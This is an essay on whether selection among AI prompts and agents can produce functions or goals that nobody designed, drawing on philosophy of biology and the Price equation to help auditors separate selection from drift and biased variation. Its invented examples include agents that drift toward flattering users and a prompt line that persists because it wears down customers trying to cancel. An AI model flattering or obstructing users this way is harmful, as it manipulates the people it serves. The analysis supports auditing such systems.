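# Can selection among AI configurations produce goals that nobody designed?

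## The question and the ideas it rests on

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which AI agents answered arithmetic questions and paid for every token, or fragment of a word, they wrote. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using altered copies of profitable agents' instructions. By the final rounds, some of those instructions included "Silence is mandatory", though nobody had asked for silence and the experimenters had not told the agents about the charge.

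Biologists have argued since Darwin over whether a process that only keeps some things and discards others can produce a purpose that nobody had in mind. The case raises the same question for AI systems, where it has practical importance. An auditor who finds an agent behaving as if it had a purpose will want to know whether it really has one and, if so, where it came from. Both of the obvious answers, that the designers wanted it or that it is a quirk of the model, may be wrong.

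In such cases, configurations survive or disappear. A configuration is everything that makes an AI model behave as it does in a particular product. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message), the memory, the tools, the workflow that connects the steps, and sometimes the weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model. Two firms can rent the same model, configure it differently and sell products that have little in common.

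At least three kinds of selector act on configurations. Markets and users select by paying for some products and abandoning others. In automated prompt search, a program writes variants of a prompt, scores them and makes new variants from the best. Agents that revise themselves rewrite their own instructions or memory based on how earlier attempts went. This last process may not be selection at all, since selection happens to populations and one agent editing one text is not obviously a population. The selectors also differ in how visible their selection criterion is, meaning whatever actually decides which variants survive. Somebody wrote down the score that a search program uses, but the criterion in a market may never have been stated.

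### What selection needs

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of the conditions in *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduces Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation); the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation); and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

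Lewontin's conditions are easy to apply to prompts. There have to be several prompts that make the model behave differently. A new prompt has to resemble the one it came from more than it resembles the others. And some prompts have to leave more copies than others because of how they make the model behave. The causal requirement is an addition, since Lewontin's list requires different rates of copying but not a particular reason for them. Most of the difficulty in telling selection from luck is in showing that behavior caused the difference.

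The list names no mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin says that cultural inheritance would do as well as genes. It does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. Nor does the list require life. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA with a copying enzyme and let copying errors supply the variants. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with copying, a resistant variant doubled in 2.0 minutes while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled in 1.0 minutes. The variant had an advantage only when the chemical was present, just as a silent prompt gains nothing where there is no penalty for using words.

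Lewontin later reworded the conditions. The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a 1985 version that requires traits to be heritable, whereas the 1970 version required reproductive success to be heritable. In the later version he also calls the three conditions necessary and sufficient. The later wording is easier to apply to an AI system, because it is fairly simple to check whether a phrase or habit passes from a prompt to its copies, and much harder to check whether profitability does.

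Selection can also act at two levels at once, in opposite directions. Lewontin reports that in one mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles inside the cell multiply at the expense of normal ones, but a fungus that carries only the abnormal kind dies. Someone judging AI configurations faces a similar ambiguity, because the thing that multiplies could be a sentence that persists through many rewritings, the whole prompt, or the product that contains the prompt. What helps a sentence persist may not help the product.

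Lewontin also warned in the 1970 paper that theories of selection on units other than the individual organism were plentiful, while direct evidence for them was almost absent. Pilgrim and colleagues make much the same complaint about the literature on AI evolution, where the arguments are largely abstract. It is easy to show that configurations could meet the three conditions, but this is weak evidence that any particular configuration owes its traits to selection.

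### Teleonomy

Selection explains why some things are common, but whether they have a purpose is a separate question. Biologists were long wary of teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to require a future state to cause a present one. Some were so careful that they would say a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, rather than that it came ashore *to* lay them.

Colin Pittendrigh thought this reluctance rested on a mistake, and in 1958 proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems. Pittendrigh argued that one could recognise and describe a system as directed at an end without claiming that the end could bring itself about. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, takes the core of the proposal to be separating description from explanation, and finds that Pittendrigh was not the first to use the word. The psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937 for describing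 people's behaviour by the purposes they seem to be carrying out, without supposing an inner trait that drives them.

Williams later changed the meaning of "teleonomy" in *The Scientific Study of Adaptation*, the closing chapter of a 1966 book, making it the name of a discipline that studies adaptation and first asks of any feature, "What is its function?" Williams set a strict rule that nobody should call an effect a function without showing that design, not chance, produced it. "Design" here means the work of natural selection and implies no designer. A beneficial effect is not evidence of adaptation. Under this rule, a biologist may call egg-laying the purpose of a turtle's trip ashore, but may not call suicide the purpose of a lemming's plunge into the water.

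Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, instead reserved the term "teleonomic" for systems that operate on a program, a code of information. This includes migrating birds and programmed computers, whose responses Mayr considered no more or less purposive than the birds'. The article also distinguishes proximate from ultimate causes, a distinction that carries over well to AI. Mayr gave both kinds of cause for a warbler's departure from New Hampshire on the night of 25 August. The proximate causes were shortening days and that day's cold air mass, and the ultimate ones were the winter shortage of insects and an inherited constitution shaped by many generations of selection. Both kinds of cause likewise explain why an agent in the simulated market wrote little. Its prompt contained an instruction to do so, and it had that prompt because terse agents had stayed solvent.

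Mayr later narrowed the definition to processes and behaviours. In the extracts compiled for an academic discussion list in *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993), he says that a teleonomic process owes its goal-directedness to a program, and that it doesn't matter whether the program came from a lucky mutation, slow selection or individual learning. This makes his version close to useless for the question here. If a developer types a prompt and a market arrives at the same prompt by elimination, the two agents are equally teleonomic, so the label can't be used to tell whether anyone planned the result.

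The program test is also easy to pass. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) recounts the philosopher Ernest Nagel's objection that the knee reflex runs on a program yet hardly seems to aim at anything. Okasha adds that the genome reacts so much to its surroundings that "program" is at best a metaphor for it. Every AI agent literally runs on a program, so Okasha's worry doesn't apply to AI, but Nagel's objection is stronger there because even agents that pursue nothing pass the test.

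Jacques Monod, in *Chance and Necessity* (1970), used the term differently. He treated teleonomy as the distinguishing feature of living things, all of which carry out one project, preserving and multiplying their kind. Hennig says that, on this account, teleonomic things are a subset of end-directed things, just as French bread knives are a subset of knives. Monod's sense does not apply to AI configurations because they are not alive.

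Given this variety of uses, Hennig is probably right that no single definition fits them all. The sense relevant to AI configurations is goal-directed organisation that arises from selection rather than from a planner's intention. It keeps Williams's requirement of a history of selection and Mayr's interest in goal-directed behaviour.

Most of these writers agree that organisms can have goals even though the evolutionary process has none. Mayr wrote that the behaviour of an individual organism is purposive, while natural selection "is definitely not", and Okasha makes the same point about Darwinism generally. Likewise, a market that weeds out wordy agents may have no goal even if the surviving agents have goals, and its lack of a goal would not show that the agents have none. The parallel is limited because most prompt-search programs select for a score that somebody wrote, whereas natural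 selection has no such score.

### Effect, function, goal and intention

A sentence like "the prompt is trying to keep the agent quiet" can mean four different things. It may mean that the prompt has an effect, meaning that the agent writes less with it than without it. It may mean that keeping the agent quiet is the prompt's function, which on one family of theories means that the prompt survived or spread because it had that effect. It may mean that the agent has a goal, so that it tends to reach the same outcome by other means when something blocks the usual ones. Or it may mean that some person, organisation or system intended the outcome, having represented it in advance and acted to bring it about.

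An effect can be useful without being an adaptation. Richard Dawkins's *Foxes in the Show* retells Williams's example of a fox that runs repeatedly along its own tracks in the snow. Its paws pack the snow down, which makes each trip easier. But the paws are not adapted for packing snow, because packing it is an unavoidable result of running on it.

The fox's coat, by contrast, has a function, since it keeps the animal warm and presumably exists because it did so for the fox's ancestors. But it has no goal, because it does not do anything, and if it gets soaked it has no other way of keeping the fox warm. Okasha similarly observes that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

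The fox's body as a whole also holds its temperature steady. When narrowing the blood vessels in the skin does not save enough heat, the muscles begin to shiver. This behavior is goal-directed in the plain sense that the body has several ways to reach the same outcome. Nobody chose that temperature as a goal, and the fox need not be aware of it.

Then a householder comes out with a shovel and clears a path through the same snow. The householder pictured the path before it existed and dug in order to have it, so this path was made with an intention. The result is the same easier walk through the snow that the fox's paws produced, though the fox's path had no function. You can tell very little about how a path was made by looking at it once it is finished.

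Establishing the most demanding of the four claims does not establish the rest. For example, a person can intend an outcome that never happens. A behaviour's function can also differ from its goal. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day, and the philosopher Larry Wright argued that the goal of this movement is constant light, because artificial lamps can steer it, while its function is a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators, but on both accounts the benefit that explains the movement is different from the light that the plankton track.

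Goals and intentions are easy to confuse when behaviour looks clever. Hunting *Portia* spiders take long detours around obstacles to reach prey, sometimes losing sight of it, and they seem to survey the ground before they set off. Okasha reports experiments in which they steered by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, with no plan of the route. Another mistake is to credit a device with an intention that belongs to its user. In the passages that Junger collected, Mayr gives the example of a thermostat, where the person who set it determines the temperature of the house.

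Okasha goes further and doubts that goal-directedness is one kind of thing. Limb regrowth, migration and writing an article work in different ways, and people have a well-documented tendency to see purposes where there are none, so these behaviors may seem to belong together only because of how we see them. This is a serious objection to treating "has a goal" as a deep fact about a system. It is a weaker objection to the narrower claim that a system reaches a specified outcome by other routes when someone blocks the usual one, because an experiment could show that claim to be false.

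Someone judging a real system therefore has four questions to answer. The question about intention comes last because one can't sensibly ask who intended an outcome without knowing which outcome is meant.

1. If a trait did spread because of one of its effects, what does that history confer on it, and does it amount to a function?
2. Did selection in fact produce this trait, or did chance, the habits of whatever writes the variants, or a link to some other trait that selection favoured?
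3. Does the system pursue the outcome as a goal, reaching it by different means when something blocks the first?
4. Did any person, organisation or system represent that outcome in advance and act to bring it about?

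## What a history of selection confers: theories of function

In a 1973 article called "Functions", the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of a thing is Z if the thing is there because it does Z, and Z results from its being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, not because hearts thump, so pumping is the heart's function and the thump is a side effect. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, describes much of the next twenty years' work as a refinement of Wright's idea, sometimes by people who resisted that description.

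Much of the trouble with Wright's theory came from the word "because". Christopher Boorse objected with the example of a leaking gas hose. The gas knocks out the person who would have repaired the hose, so the leak is there because it releases gas, yet nobody would call releasing gas the leak's function. Similarly, a stray character could stay in a prompt because it crashes the program for editing prompts. Wright's successors wanted a sense of "because" that would attribute functions to hearts but not to leaks, and many of them found it in selection.

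An invented case helps show where the theories differ. A firm sells customer-service agents to online shops. The agents all run on one language model, so the firm adds variety by having another model write a random sentence into each new agent's system prompt. One agent gets "Repeat the order number first." Shops keep some agents and cancel others, and the firm starts each new agent from a copy of a kept agent's prompt. Nobody at the firm reads the prompts. Two years later, most of the agents have the sentence. Suppose it spread because customers who see the order number notice when the agent has opened the wrong order, so these agents refund the wrong person less often. The sentence also makes replies slightly longer, which nobody minds. (In real cases we rarely know why a sentence spread, and working out which effect mattered is a separate problem.) Under Wright's formula, the function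 of the sentence is to expose mix-ups.

### Copies and makers

Ruth Millikan set out a theory of "proper functions" in a 1984 book and condensed it in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). On this theory, an item can get the proper function F by being copied, directly or through other copies, from earlier items that did F. Those items must have done F partly because of features that the copying preserved, and the new item must exist because they did F. This removes the apparent paradox in Wright's formula that an effect explains its own cause, because the effects of earlier items explain why later copies exist. For example, the sentence is in today's agents because the same sentence in earlier agents exposed mix-ups.

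Defining function by a history of copying also allows for malfunction. Justin Garson, one of the most active current defenders of these theories, compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, since all three depend on the past. The ability to perform a function depends on the present, so a thing can have a function it can no longer perform. Suppose the firm moves to a new version of the model, which takes "order number" to mean the customer's phone number. The sentence no longer exposes mix-ups, but exposing them is still its function, so it is malfunctioning.

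In Millikan's theory, a thing can also get a function from the device that produced it. It has a derived proper function if the device produced it as a means of performing the device's own function. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, works through Millikan's example of honeybees. The mechanism behind a bee's dance has the function of producing a dance that matches the position of the nectar the bee has found, and so of sending other bees there. A dance that sends them southeast has the function of doing so even if no bee has performed it before, because a mechanism with that sort of function produced it in the normal way.

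Human purposes can do the same. If an engineer had typed the order-number sentence in order to expose mix-ups, it would have had that function from the first minute. The model in the example was only adding random sentences, so the most its product could derive from its origin is the function of supplying variety. A request to "write something that will cut refunds" is harder to place. One could trace the function to the person who made the request and treat the model as that person's tool. Or one could put the model where the bee's dance mechanism stands, but then, as Roloff points out, the product has no derived function unless its producer has a function to pass on. Someone would have to show that the model's habit of doing what people ask has a proper function, presumably from training. (The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that some kinds of learning do more than this and give an artificial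 system goals.)

A sentence could have functions of both kinds, and they could conflict. An engineer might write "Offer an alternative before cancelling" to be helpful, while shops might keep the agents with this instruction because customers give up trying to cancel. The sentence's derived function would then be to help customers, and its direct function to wear them down. Harriet Fagerberg counts such conflicts against liberal theories of function. Garson answers that the older theories have them too, since selection can favour a trait at one level and oppose it at another, and he sees them more as interesting than as a problem. These conflicts are probably among the more useful things the theory can describe for people auditing AI products.

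In the plainest version of the theory, Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. An old objection was that William Harvey worked out the heart's function two centuries before Darwin, so he can't have meant anything about selection by "function". Millikan treated the theory as an account of what functions are, whatever anyone has in mind, much as chemistry gives an account of what water is. But Neander thought one could also defend it as an analysis of the concept modern biologists use.

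Buller (1998) quotes a standard definition of function that requires selection for the trait "over alternative items", and notes that a weaker version is also in use. Suppose the firm had put the order-number sentence in every prompt from the start. The sentence would have helped every agent, and every copy would have inherited it, but no shop would have chosen between an agent with it and one without. Under the stricter definition, the sentence would then have no selected function, however useful it was. Much of the text in real prompts is probably in this position, since products often start from a shared template.

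### How long a function lasts

So far, the theory sets no limit on how long a trait keeps a function it was selected for. Ostriches inherited their wings from ancestors that flew, and on a simple reading of Millikan, the wings are still for flying. García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) raise this case as an objection in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, along with the eyes of certain cavefish and human wisdom teeth, which can come through crooked or get stuck in about a quarter of people.

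Godfrey-Smith's 1994 amendment deals with most of these examples. It defines a trait's functions as the dispositions that explain why selection recently maintained the trait. Paul Griffiths proposed that "recently" should cover a period long enough for the trait to have begun to decay if it had been contributing nothing.

Griffiths's measure applies rather well to prompts, but its result depends on how the firm copies them. Suppose the shops upgrade their databases so that an agent can no longer open the wrong order. The sentence now only lengthens replies. If each copying has a one-in-ten chance of dropping any given sentence, a useless sentence has roughly an even chance of lasting through seven copyings and about a 12% chance of lasting through twenty, so the function lapses somewhere in the first couple of dozen copyings after the upgrade. But if the firm copies prompts exactly, a useless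 sentence is never lost. No period is then long enough for the measure to apply, and a sentence's presence in a prompt for two years is no evidence that it ever did anything.

### Whether copying is necessary

Millikan and Neander both limit functions to things that leave copies. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, drops this requirement. On this theory, a function of a trait is an activity that caused the trait's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population. A trait that was never copied can therefore have a function if the activity helped it outlast the alternatives.

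Garson's main example is the synapse, the connection between a nerve cell and either another nerve cell or a muscle. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, and two weeks later only one does. Synapses seem to compete in the visual system too. If experimenters cover one of a kitten's eyes from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. If they cover both, the neurons go on responding to both, so disuse alone can't explain the lost connections. Although synapses have no offspring, Garson holds that the survivor acquires a new function, namely whatever it did that let it outlast its rivals.

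People accepted the older theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there, and allows for malfunction. The argument is that a history of outlasting rivals does all of this too, so requiring copying looks arbitrary. Roloff replies that Millikan's theory could always give new synapses a derived function, because an evolved mechanism for fitting the brain to its surroundings produced them. This reply is fair for brains but helps less with AI products, because nothing gave the market for customer-service agents a proper function that it could pass on.

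So the dispute matters for some real arrangements. A second firm might launch a hundred agents, half with the order-number sentence, and never copy any. If the shops have cancelled most of the agents without the sentence a year later, it has acquired a direct function according to Garson, provided the agents form a population, but not according to Millikan and Neander.

The proviso comes from a long debate about whether selection could give rocks functions. Soft rocks on a beach wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is *for* withstanding waves, or that a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned. Garson first answered that the rocks are not a population because they have no effect on one another's survival. Neander replied that rocks in a pile would grind against each other. Garson then borrowed a measure of linkage, the share of possible pairs that actually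 interact. In a pyramid of ten rocks, 18 of the 45 possible pairs interact, a linkage of 0.4, while synapses competing for a single place on a muscle fibre have a linkage close to 1. Critics responded with the example of rocks in a tumbler, where more pairs would interact. Garson now requires that members of a population be of the same type and affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. Animals sharing a water hole can meet this requirement, but rocks cannot.

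This definition separates some AI cases that look alike. Agents that compete for the same shops' budgets share a resource. Prompts in a search that keeps the best ten arguably do too, because each place that one prompt takes is lost to the others. But if a company tests every agent separately and retires any that scores below 80%, the case is more like the beach. Lewontin's bacteria, which divide in more broth than they can use, are under selection but would acquire no functions.

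It seems odd for such a large difference to depend on whether the company keeps the best ten or everything above 80%, since in both cases the sentence is there because it exposed mix-ups. Garson excludes rocks because biologists don't speak of rocks malfunctioning, and a definition should respect the usage it sets out to explain. Usage for prompts isn't settled, so this reason is weaker here, and a judge could drop the shared-resource condition without much loss. The "same type" condition is awkward too. *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* raises the case of organisms that would acquire functions by competing with other species, and agents built on different companies' models compete for the same customers all the time.

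### Functions that need no past

Robert Cummins, in *Functional Analysis* (1975), rejected the assumption that the point of naming a function is to explain why the thing is there. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes his main argument, that what a heart does is causally irrelevant to its presence because it does nothing until it is already there. For Cummins, a function is a part's contribution to some capacity of a larger system that somebody wants to understand. We can understand how the agent gets orders right by breaking the process into steps: a tool fetches an order, the sentence makes the agent show which order it fetched, and the customer checks it. The sentence's function is to show the order, and that would be its function even if an engineer had written it yesterday.

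The drawback of Cummins's account is that a thing's function changes with the question being asked. Someone trying to explain the agent's computing bill could say that the function of the sentence is to add words. Malfunction also becomes hard to make sense of. Garson, following Neander, gives the example of a crushed kneecap that no longer lets the knee extend. If "function" means only the activity that a structure makes possible, the crushed kneecap is just a different structure with different effects, not a malfunctioning one. Millikan regards both her notion and Cummins's as legitimate, with different aims, and has complained that the literature keeps setting them against each other. Her view seems right, and in practice an engineer debugging an agent will mostly want Cummins's notion, while somebody asking where the agent's habits came from will want Millikan's.

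On organisational accounts, defended by Matteo Mossio and colleagues among others, a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. The heart and the body form such a loop, because the heart supplies the body with blood and the body keeps rebuilding the heart. Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, describes such systems as autonomous, meaning that they exchange matter and energy with their surroundings while regulating that exchange and maintaining their own organisation. The customer-service agent does none of this. Its prompt is a file that would remain unchanged on a disk if the agent never ran again. There is a looser loop through the business, in which the sentence keeps shops paying and their payments keep the servers running. In that loop, the sentence has a function in the firm. The agents in the simulated market that Pilgrim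 and colleagues built come closer to having a loop of their own, because each paid for its words and went bankrupt when it couldn't.

Functions can also come from somebody's purpose. *Function and Teleology* gives the example of windscreen wipers, which are on the car because the manufacturer put them there to remove water. On a theory that bases functions only on purposes, the order-number sentence has no function at first, because nobody put it there to do anything. It gains one when a manager reads the prompts, sees what the sentence does and decides to leave it in. Users can add functions too, as when people open paint tins with screwdrivers.

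Makers' purposes settle the function of a wiper because the makers had a purpose for it, but the firm had no purpose for this sentence. A defender of designers' purposes therefore can't settle the sentence's function by pointing out that prompts are artefacts. Garson offers the theory only for biological function, but he is also willing to consider functions for social institutions that outlast others because of something they do. A line of text that nobody reads, and that has spread through customers' choices, seems at least as good a candidate.

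### New traits and Swampman

The order-number sentence exposed mix-ups just as well on the day it first appeared as it does now. But under every version of the selected-effects theory, exposing mix-ups was not its function then, unless it had a derived function. Garson says that nothing in biology has a function until it has gone through a few rounds of selection. García-Valdecasas and Deacon find it counterintuitive that, when a mutation gives an animal a useful new organ, the organ should become functional only in the animal's descendants.

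The usual reply is that the first organ can be called useful, while "function" is reserved for explaining why a trait persists. This reply is adequate within its limits, but it means that two similar-sounding claims about an AI product need different evidence. One can test whether a sentence helps by running the agent with and without it, but showing that helping is its selected function requires a record of what happened to earlier agents.

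The most extreme example is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, while by coincidence the tree's molecules rearrange themselves into an exact replica of him. The replica's heart pumps blood, but the replica has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects theory pumping is not the heart's function, and the heart would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. Millikan accepted this consequence for accidental duplicates. On this view, a thing's function depends on its history, just as being someone's brother depends on parentage rather than resemblance.

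An exact duplicate with a different history is only a thought experiment for animals, but it is ordinary for text. Another firm's model may write "Repeat the order number first" with no connection to the sentence that spread for two years. The two prompts could be identical, yet only one would contain a sentence with a selected function. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to prefer Cummins. Accepting it means accepting that nobody can read a function off a prompt, however suggestive the wording, and that the evidence is in logs and version histories. The difference in history doesn't matter for predicting what the two agents will do next.

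### Two recent critiques

García-Valdecasas and Deacon think the theory has deeper problems than odd cases. Two of their objections are that it can't tell proper functions from incidental ones, and that it can't tell working traits from neutral or broken ones. For example, we inherited the redness of heart muscle along with its pumping, so redness would have to count as a function. They aim these objections at "bare" versions of the theory, on which an effect is a function if the trait's ancestors had that effect and the trait persisted. Defenders of versions that require selection *for* the effect can answer that redness made no difference to which animals survived. In the running example, the longer replies correspond to the redness.

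Their other two objections apply to every version. They argue that natural selection is a passive filter that does no physical work. Organisms do the work of staying alive and producing the surplus from which the filter removes some. Whatever is good about a trait must therefore be in place before selection acts on it, and a theory that traces function to selection will lead only to earlier and earlier selection. They propose to define function by the work an organism does from moment to moment against its own tendency to break down. For example, one could measure the work a mammal does to keep warm against the rate at which it loses heat.

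Defenders of the theory can accept most of this. They don't need selection to do the pumping, only for the pumping of earlier hearts to have affected which animals left offspring. The definition also avoids the regress, because it refers to the *effects* of ancestral traits and doesn't require those effects to have been functions. The first primitive heart had an effect but no function, and later hearts have a function because of that effect. Defenders still need to explain how the first useful effect arose, though few have claimed to do so. The proposed replacement is little help with prompts, because prompts do nothing to prevent their own decay.

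Whatever one makes of the rest of the critique, it rightly points out that the variants selection eliminates may also have been useful, since selection favours the better of the available variants. A sentence that disappeared from the firm's prompts, for example, may have been useful but less so than the one that replaced it.

Rama offers a different criticism, drawn from a movement in biology that gives development and the organism's own activity a larger role in evolution. If selection is an outside force that imposes order on random variation, Rama argues, the theory doesn't explain how traits persist, since organisms have to rebuild their traits in every generation and selection does none of the rebuilding. It also doesn't explain how to classify traits that are neither selected nor accidental. For example, if zebra stripes had never helped a zebra and came from the way patterns form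 in growing tissue, they would have no selected function, but it would be wrong to call them a "lucky accident". Rama would reverse the usual slogan, "no function without selection", to say that there is no selection without function, but admits that nobody has yet worked out a full theory based on this idea.

The reply about persistence is that selection was meant to be only part of the explanation, as Garson says explicitly. The theory can accommodate the stripes by allowing more than two categories, because selection can be necessary for a function without everything else being luck. Garson's wording sometimes suggests otherwise, and Rama is right to object to it.

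But the critique has more force for prompts than for zebras. The sentences in the invented case were random, whereas a real language model asked for random sentences will write the kind that prompts usually contain, and may well lean towards ones that work. A sentence can then be common because models keep writing it, and it was already useful before customers chose to keep the agents that carry it. The selected-effects theory would still be true in such a case, but it would explain much less than it seems to.

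### What carries over to AI systems

People on opposite sides of these disputes can agree about whether the order-number sentence is common because it exposed mix-ups. Cummins could decline to call that its function, and García-Valdecasas and Deacon could call it a record of what got through a filter, without denying that it happened. So before calling anything a function, a judge can state the full historical claim: the sentence spread among these agents, in preference to these alternatives, over this period, because it had this effect. Rama complains that philosophers often ascribe functions without waiting for the history. That is understandable with animals, whose history is usually lost, but less so for a firm that keeps its logs.

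The claim is also about a population. Garson doubts that selection ever explains why one particular zebra has stripes, as opposed to why zebras generally do. An auditor usually examines one agent. The market's history may explain why such sentences are common, but not how that agent got its copy, which someone could have typed in by hand.

If the claim holds up, the history adds a standard that the sentence can fail to meet and that doesn't depend on anybody's intentions. When the new model version starts repeating phone numbers, it makes sense to say that the sentence is malfunctioning, even though nobody meant it to do anything. The standard doesn't imply approval. Garson calls functions "normative" only in the sense that failure is possible. The sentence that spread because it wore customers down is working properly when they give up and malfunctioning when they manage to cancel.

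None of this makes exposing mix-ups a goal. The sentence has a function in the same way the fox's coat does, and neither can switch to another method when the first one fails. If customers stop reading order numbers, the sentence will still produce them. The agent that carries the sentence might instead start asking for the delivery address, and go on trying until it found some way to catch a wrong order. That would be a reason to talk about a goal, but the evidence would come from what the agent does when something blocks it, which a record of renewed contracts can't show, however long it is.

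## How to tell selection from drift, biased variation and side effects

Suppose a firm finds that its agents flatter users more than they did a year ago. The cause could be selection, if users kept the agents that flattered them and the firm copied those agents' prompts. It could be drift, if the firm copied flattering prompts by luck and not because they were more successful. It could be biased variation, if the language model that rewrites prompts tends to add compliments, so that new variants start out more flattering. Or flattery could be a side effect that spread only because the same prompts did something else that users wanted.

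### Splitting a change into two parts

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who took up evolutionary theory in middle age, published an equation in 1970 that separates the effect of selection from whatever happens during copying. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes it like this:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is the value of some trait in each parent, and Δz̄ is the change in its average from parents to their copies. The relative fitness w is the number of copies a parent leaves, divided by the average number. The first term on the right, the covariance, measures selection. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term measures transmission, which is the average change in the trait from parent to copy, weighted by the number of copies each parent leaves.

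In a hypothetical example, four prompts make an agent flatter users in 10, 20, 30 and 40% of its replies, an average of 25%. The prompts are copied 0, 1, 1 and 2 times respectively, and the model that rewrites each copy adds 2 percentage points of flattery. The copies produce flattery in 22, 32, 42 and 42% of replies, an average of 34.5%.

The selection term is the average of each prompt's flattery times its relative fitness, minus the original average flattery of 25. Relative fitness here equals the number of copies, because the average number is one. The products are 0, 20, 30 and 80, which average 32.5, so the selection term is 7.5. The transmission term is the average of the 2 added points times each prompt's number of copies. Those products are 0, 2, 2 and 4, which average 2. So selection accounts for 7.5 points of the rise and biased variation for 2.

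The 10% prompt adds nothing to the second term because it left no copies to rewrite. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), Steven Frank discusses another version, which Okasha favours, that moves every effect of fitness into the first term. The two versions agree here because each rewriting adds the same amount. If rewriting instead added 4 points to copies of the most flattering prompt and none to the others, the standard version would still give 7.5 and 2, but Okasha's would give 8.5 and 1. Frank sees advantages and disadvantages in each. Anyone who reports such a split should say which version they used.

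The equation holds for any two populations and does not predict anything about the next generation. Critics have compared it to a footballer saying that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that.

The split matters because quite different histories can produce the same trend. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, and songs became simpler in all three versions of the simulation. In one, simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners picked teachers at random but tended to simplify what they heard. In the last, singers of *complicated* songs attracted more learners, who then forgot so much that songs became simpler anyway. The three curves look almost identical. It is easy to do the same with the four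 prompts:

| What users do | Copies left by the 10, 20, 30 and 40% prompts | Points each rewriting adds | Selection | Biased variation | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour flattery | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2 | +7.5 | +2 | 34.5% |
| Ignore flattery | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 9.5 | 0 | +9.5 | 34.5% |
| Avoid flattery | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 17 | −7.5 | +17 | 34.5% |

Biologists can often infer selection from a steady trend towards useful traits, because DNA copying rarely favours changes in any particular direction. Nettle argues that we can't assume this about culture, because people change what they learn in consistent ways. Language models that rewrite prompts probably change them in consistent ways too.

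*Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists the fairly modest records the calculation needs: an ancestor population, a descendant population, each member's trait value, and which ancestor each descendant came from. The ancestor population includes the prompts that failed, so a firm that deletes them cannot calculate the selection term.

### Neutral controls, repeated runs and lineages

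The 7.5 points count as selection only by the equation's definition, which uses the number of copies each prompt actually left, and luck may have determined those numbers. If the parent of each of the four copies had been drawn at random, 35 of the 256 equally likely draws would have raised the average by at least 7.5 points before any rewriting, a chance of about 14%. One generation of four prompts is therefore weak evidence against luck. Gardner shows how to remove luck from the equation by defining fitness as the *expected* number of copies, but a firm's logs contain only the actual numbers.

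A neutral control estimates what would have happened without selection. The experimenter runs a similar population with the same rewriting model and replacement rate, but chooses survivors and parents at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran such a control alongside their simulated markets. In the flattery example, the neutral populations would still rise by 2 points a generation on average, because the rewriting bias remains. Their spread around that average would show the size of drift, typically 5.6 points in one generation with four prompts and 1.1 points with a hundred equally varied prompts. Subtracting the neutral populations' average rise from the real population's rise gives an estimate of the effect of selection.

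This estimate is valid only if rewriting has the same bias in both populations, which may be false. A model might add more compliments to a prompt that already contains many, or it might have little left to add once an agent flatters everyone. Selection would then lead to prompts where the bias is different, and the neutral control would never reach them. One remedy is to take prompts from several stages of the real run, have the model rewrite each many times, and measure the bias at each stage.

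Repeating the whole run guards against counting related agents as independent evidence. Twenty agents that share a phrase may have inherited it from one ancestor, which makes them closer to one observation than to twenty, so it makes sense to count runs instead. If a trait were equally likely to rise or fall in each run by chance, it would rise in all ten runs about once in a thousand times. The neutral control is still needed to rule out biased variation, because a bias in the rewriting model pushes every run the same way.

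A real market can't be rerun, so the closest substitute for repeated runs is to compare regions or product lines that started from different prompts and had little contact afterwards, though they may well share a rewriting model and customer trends.

Lineage records show which earlier prompt each new one came from. If 80 of 100 prompts contain the same sentence and inherited it from one ancestor, copying spread it. If the model wrote the sentence afresh in forty separate lineages, biased variation is the better explanation. But a takeover by one lineage does not prove selection, because in any finite population with random survival, the descendants of one founder eventually take over. A takeover is evidence of selection only if it happens faster than in the neutral control.

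Lineages also stop making sense when a model writes each new prompt after reading dozens of old ones. Nettle cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that something with too many parents has none. Nobody can then assign copies to parents, so the Price equation has no definite inputs.

### Selection of a trait and selection for it

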